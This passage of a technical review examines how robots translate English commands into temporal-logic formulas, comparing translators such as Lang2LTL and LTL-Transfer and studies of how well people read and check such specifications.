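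GinSign had trained on all three settings, which gave it an advantage over Lang2LTL's untrained matching. When English and colleagues left one setting out of training, GinSign chose objects and places there with an F1 score, which counts both missed and mistaken matches, of between 61% and 68%, depending on the setting. Matching now works well in familiar settings, but it is still weak in new places, where Lang2LTL was meant to work without retraining.

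### New formulas since 2023

Constrained decoding restricts a model's output after training. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, also applied this restriction during training. Suppose a model gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.6, other valid symbols 0.2 and invalid ones 0.2. Blocking the invalid symbols raises the probability of the correct one to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 0.51 to 0.29. Training then adjusts the model only to distinguish between valid symbols, because the invalid ones are already blocked.

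With 2,000 training examples, the method scored between 99.1% and 99.9% on three older datasets, one of them derived from the 2018 work. When the researchers trained models on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, accuracy was 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which dataset they left out. A score above 99% was therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere, although unfamiliar commands cannot explain the whole drop, because in the same experiment the models scored only 48% to 73% on the datasets they had trained on.

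Schön, Banse and colleagues at ETH Zürich give a more direct measurement in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (November 2026). They wanted a translator small enough to run on a robot's own computer, so they used a classifier that chooses among given answers instead of generating text. For simpler tasks, one pass through the network answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the command forbids a place and which one. For nested formulas, the classifier fills in the formula level by level, and the result is always a valid formula. For the store-and-bank formula, it would choose ∧, then F and U, then `store`, ¬ and `bank`, and finally the second `store`, which takes four passes for seven symbols.

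The group tested the translators on three sets of commands. The first refers to numbered places and objects, such as "street 5". The second requires formulas whose structure does not occur in the training data. The third is for a rover that inspects a mine. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | Numbered places | New structures | Mine rover |
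|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best fine-tuned local language model | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |

The last two are large models that run in data centres. They worked from prompts without training on these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra ran at low reasoning effort, so better results may be possible. For them, the middle column mainly tests performance on unusual, deeply nested formulas.

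The errors in that column are almost all in structure rather than names, because the only propositions were five colours and each translator received the ones in the sentence as options. When Schön and colleagues trained their small translator only on the sentences supplied with the dataset, it scored 44.1%, and in one run 96% of its errors had the wrong arrangement of operators. Adding about 23,500 generated sentences with more varied formulas raised the score to 66.3%, even though none of the added formulas had the structure of a test formula. The small translator still gets a third of the new formulas wrong, and the two large models about a quarter.

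## What can be checked, and what the checks miss

The best translators still get about a quarter of unfamiliar formulas wrong, so it matters which errors software can catch before the robot moves. Checking that a plan satisfies a formula is easier than checking that the formula expresses what the speaker wanted, or that its propositions match the actual street.

### Does the plan fulfil the formula?

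Lang2LTL passes its formulas to a planner that Oh, Patel and colleagues introduced in *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (2019). The planner combines the map with the formula's automaton, as in the store-and-bank example, and saves time by working at several levels of detail. For "go to the kitchen before going to the second floor", it can treat a floor as a single place when its rooms don't matter.

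Liu and colleagues tried the combination on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in two indoor spaces with labelled landmarks such as desks, couches and elevators. For this trial they trained the translator further on 120,000 sentences, made by joining pairs of commands from their data. They compared it with Code as Policies, an earlier system in which a language model writes a Python program for the robot. Their tables list 58 commands:

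| Commands | Number | Lang2LTL correct | Code as Policies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, and translated correctly by Lang2LTL | 40 | 40 | 17 |
| Impossible, so the robot should stop | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Mistranslated by Lang2LTL | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 58 | 52 | 26 |

The paper's headline result covers only 52 of the 58 commands. Lang2LTL's perfect score on those 52 means little, because they are the ones it translated correctly. The text reports 23 successes for Code as Policies on the same 52, but the tables show 24. On all 58 commands, Lang2LTL scored 90% and Code as Policies 45%, which is still a large gap. However, the two systems were set up differently. Code as Policies had only six example commands to learn from, but it could call a ready-made function that drove the robot across the map and avoided named places, while Lang2LTL's planner had to work out every move between neighbouring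 points.

The planner adds a check for impossible commands. Six of the twelve impossible commands contradict themselves. For example, "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter" translates to F counter ∧ G ¬counter. The other six seem to be impossible only because of the building. "Find the kitchen counter, in addition avoid the doorway" is a reasonable request unless the doorway is the only way to the counter. In that case, the planner finds no route to "done" in the combined model, and the robot stays put. The user can't tell from an abort which part of the command to change, but Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier work by Raman and colleagues on finding the unsatisfiable part of a formula and reporting which command caused it.

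The planner does not help catch the six mistranslations. For example, Lang2LTL handled "at least five times" but not "at least six times". If a wrong formula describes a possible task, the planner will carry it out just as it would the right one.

This planner also needs to know how the robot's actions change its position. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *LTL-Transfer*, worked with a robot that has to learn this by trial and error, and asked when it can safely reuse old skills for a new formula. Suppose it has learned to fetch an axe and, separately, to fetch wood. It can then fulfil F (axe ∧ F wood) by using one skill after the other. The stricter F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe), which has the same structure as the store-and-bank formula, is riskier, because the route it learned to the axe may run through the wood. LTL-Transfer deals with this as follows:

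1. It cuts the behaviour learned in training into skills. For each skill it records which conditions hold while the robot is using it, which condition ends it, and how often it succeeds from each place on the map.
2. It builds the automaton for the new formula and deletes every transition for which it has no safe skill. A skill is safe if none of the conditions recorded for it could move the automaton to "broken".
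3. The robot uses the safe skill most likely to advance the task. If the task doesn't advance, it discards that skill and tries the next.
4. If there is no path to "done", or no safe skill left, the robot stops.

After training on 50 formulas, the simulated robot completed over 90% of 500 new tasks and never broke an ordering rule. LTL2Action, a neural network trained on the same formulas, broke rules about as often as a robot that moved at random. A robot that never moved would also break no rules, so the lack of violations matters only together with the completion rate. The 500 tasks came in five sets of 100. Three sets had lenient orders or none, so no mistake in them was irreversible, and the robot completed nearly all of those tasks. With an overall rate of 90%, it could therefore have completed only about 75% of the tasks in the other two sets, which contained strict orders.

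Because of this caution, LTL-Transfer does not attempt some tasks that are possible. In one demonstration, the robot Spot had learned to fetch a book before going to desk A, and juice before going to desk B. It could combine these skills into eight new delivery sequences, but did not attempt two tasks that required a strict order of steps. One of them required it to reach the book before going near desk A, the juice or desk B. Its skill for fetching the book kept it away from desk A but was not guaranteed to avoid the juice or desk B. In simulation, many failures happened partway through a task, when the robot had no safe skill left to use.

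The method also covers only formulas that a finite run can fulfil. This excludes permanent prohibitions such as G ¬kitchen.

### Does the formula say what the person meant?

Two of the group's own papers contain formulas that do not match the English beside them. In a table of examples, Gopalan and colleagues translate "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" as

F B ∧ ¬G R

The second half, ¬G R, means "not always in the red room". A robot that starts in the hallway, crosses the red room and enters the blue one satisfies it, because the robot was not in the red room at every step. F B is also true, because the robot reaches the blue room, so the run passes. The second half adds nothing to F B, since any robot that reaches the blue room is outside the red room at that step. The prohibition should be G ¬R, or ¬R U B if it applies only until the robot reaches the blue room. The translation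 of "While avoiding yellow navigate to green" in the same table has the same fault.

The other case is in Liu and colleagues' list of patterns for Lang2LTL. The list gives ¬F a as the formula for visiting a place at least once, but ¬F a means never going there. The formula should be F a.

Both errors may be misprints. Gopalan and colleagues describe their Turtlebot as responding accurately to commands that included avoiding rooms, so their software may have used the right formula. In the Lang2LTL list, someone may have accidentally copied the negation sign from the row above, which gives the formulas for "at most" a given number of visits. Those formulas begin with ¬F. The formula for at least two visits, in the same row as the error, has no negation sign.

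If the data contained such a fault, though, the accuracy scores would not reveal it. Suppose every "avoid" command in a dataset were paired with a formula like F B ∧ ¬G R. A network that learned to reproduce these formulas would score 100%, and one that produced the correct G ¬R would score zero. Testing for logical equivalence instead of identical symbols would not help, because the output would still be compared with the faulty formula. That formula would also pass checks for grammar and satisfiability, and a planner could fulfil it.

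Some other checks would catch it. For example, software can test whether deleting part of a formula changes which runs pass. On a map with separate rooms, deleting ¬G R changes nothing, which strongly suggests an error. The same test would miss the error in ¬F a, because deleting any symbol there changes which runs pass. To find that error, someone has to compare the formula with the English.

### How well people read formulas

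Advocates of formal specifications often call them interpretable, which suggests that a person could do this comparison. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand LTL. They began the project after two of them attended a talk on LTL in robot planning. The roboticist giving the talk made a mistake while introducing the logic, and nobody in the audience pointed it out.

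They first had 90 students at a US university write and answer questions, which showed where people went wrong. They then tested three further groups on translating formulas into English, translating English into formulas, and deciding whether a given trace satisfies a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues followed up in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They put similar questions to people at a specialist symposium and some of their colleagues, and asked what each formula means for runs that end and for runs that never do.

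| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 symposium respondents (follow-up) | 20% | 34% |

The formulas were short, and most were about a panel with three coloured lights. When writing formulas, people most often left out a G. Without it, a rule such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on" applies only to the first step of the run. When reading formulas, many thought that "x until y" can be true even if y never happens. Someone who believes this would think ¬kitchen U living_room allows the robot to stand in the hallway forever.

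Even some researchers, when asked to write that a light is on in exactly one state, mistakenly wrote F (red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula requires a last moment at which the light is on, but allows it to flash many times before that. A robot given the equivalent formula for "visit the desk exactly once" could visit the desk ten times and still satisfy it.

These results favour having software write the formulas and people read them, because every group was better at reading formulas than writing them. But a reader who gets one formula in five or six wrong is not a dependable check. To approve a robot's task, the reader must also do more than paraphrase the formula and judge whether it rules out everything that should not happen.

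Siu, Leahy and Mann tested that judgement in *STL* ("Surprisingly Tricky Logic", 2023). They used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles numerical measurements and time limits. The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether the blue team would win with every plan that satisfied the specification, could lose with some of those plans, or had no plan that satisfied it.

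The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score 50% on average. The participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. In a safety check, this is the worse kind of error because it lets faulty specifications through. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

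Many participants preferred specifications written in words, but these did not significantly improve their scores, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley and colleagues (2024) tried a teaching method called active learning. Accuracy averaged 65% and did not differ significantly among people who had active learning, people who had active learning with feedback, and people who had neither.

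Both studies of signal temporal logic used a harder task than a robot's owner would usually face. Someone checking the translation of their own command already knows what they meant and has only one sentence to compare. That may well be easier, but the assumption should be tested. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable and found none that had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

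They recommend trying other ways of presenting a specification, such as showing example runs beside it or asking people to choose between several specifications. Example runs would help people catch the error in the red room formula. Few would notice that ¬ and G are in the wrong order, but most would object to a drawing of the robot crossing the red room.

### Asking the user, and guarantees for translation

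Quartey, Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris (2024) presented LIMP in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*. LIMP translates an instruction into a symbolic form based on temporal logic, then builds behaviour that is correct with respect to that form. The form is also meant to show the user how the robot has understood the instruction. Users should be able to check this before the robot moves, as LIMP allows. How much this helps depends on whether they notice errors in the form, which participants in the reading studies struggled to do.

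*ConformalNL2LTL*, by Wang, Sundarsingh and colleagues (2025), builds a formula through a series of questions to a language model and asks for help when the model is too uncertain. It decides when to ask using conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs a set of commands with known correct formulas. Suppose there are 99 such commands, each scored by how unsure the model was of the correct answer. The threshold is the 95th lowest score. If a new command comes from the same source as the 99, its correct answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of falling at or below the threshold. The system keeps every answer that scores at or below the threshold. If only one is left, it continues, and otherwise it asks for help.

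The user can choose the success rate, and the guarantee holds for any language model. But the rate is an average over many commands. At 95%, about five translations in a hundred can be wrong, and the user can't tell in advance which ones. One of them could be the command that keeps the robot out of the road. The guarantee also assumes that new commands resemble the old ones. A system calibrated on office errands has no guarantee for directions around a city, and the scores in new settings since 2023 show how much that can matter. "Correct" also means only that a translation agrees with the reference formula. If the reference for "avoid the red room" is ¬G R, which only requires the robot to be outside the room at some point, the guarantee counts that wrong formula as correct.

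### Are the propositions true of the world?

A formula can have the right structure and still send the robot to the wrong place. Lang2LTL chooses at random between places with identical descriptions, so if the map has two such cafés, it might translate "meet me at the café" as F cafe_2. The robot's plan fulfils the formula, but half the time the person is waiting at the other café.

Asking the user resolves this when the café is a destination. If the command is to avoid the café, picking one at random would leave the robot free to enter the other. The formula G ¬cafe_1 ∧ G ¬cafe_2 is safe under either reading, so the robot needs to ask only if avoiding both cafés makes the rest of the task impossible.

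A proposition also needs a precise test for when it is true, which its name alone does not supply. In the simulation for LTL-Transfer, "wood" becomes true when the robot enters a square that contains wood. Spot first moves to the square with the book and then tries to pick it up. If "book" were also defined by location for Spot, F (book ∧ F desk_a) would be true even if the robot dropped the book and went to the desk with an empty gripper. A formula for delivery needs a proposition such as "holding the book" and a sensor to detect when that is true.

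Sensors make mistakes, and the automaton has no way to correct them. Suppose that at each step away from the bank, a camera has an independent 1% chance of reporting that the robot is there. Over 50 such steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. One false report moves the automaton for the store-and-bank command to "bank visited", and the planner then sends the robot to the store. The recorded trace (street, bank, store) satisfies the formula even though the robot actually went street, street, store and never visited the bank.

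For prohibitions, missed detections are more dangerous than false ones. If the camera fails to recognise the kitchen, the robot can drive through it while G ¬kitchen still holds in the record. Raising the camera's threshold for reporting a place reduces falsely recorded visits to the bank but makes the camera more likely to miss the kitchen, so one setting is unlikely to suit both.

A sign that looks like the bank's will probably cause two false reports in a row, so requiring two reports before the automaton moves would help less than if the errors were independent. With independent errors, the chance of two false reports in a row would be 1 in 10,000 at any given pair of steps. The robot would do better to move closer or look from another angle, which is the kind of information-gathering action that Tellex and Watkins argue robots depend on. The Spot trial of Lang2LTL did not test this,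 because the researchers had supplied a map with the landmarks already labelled.
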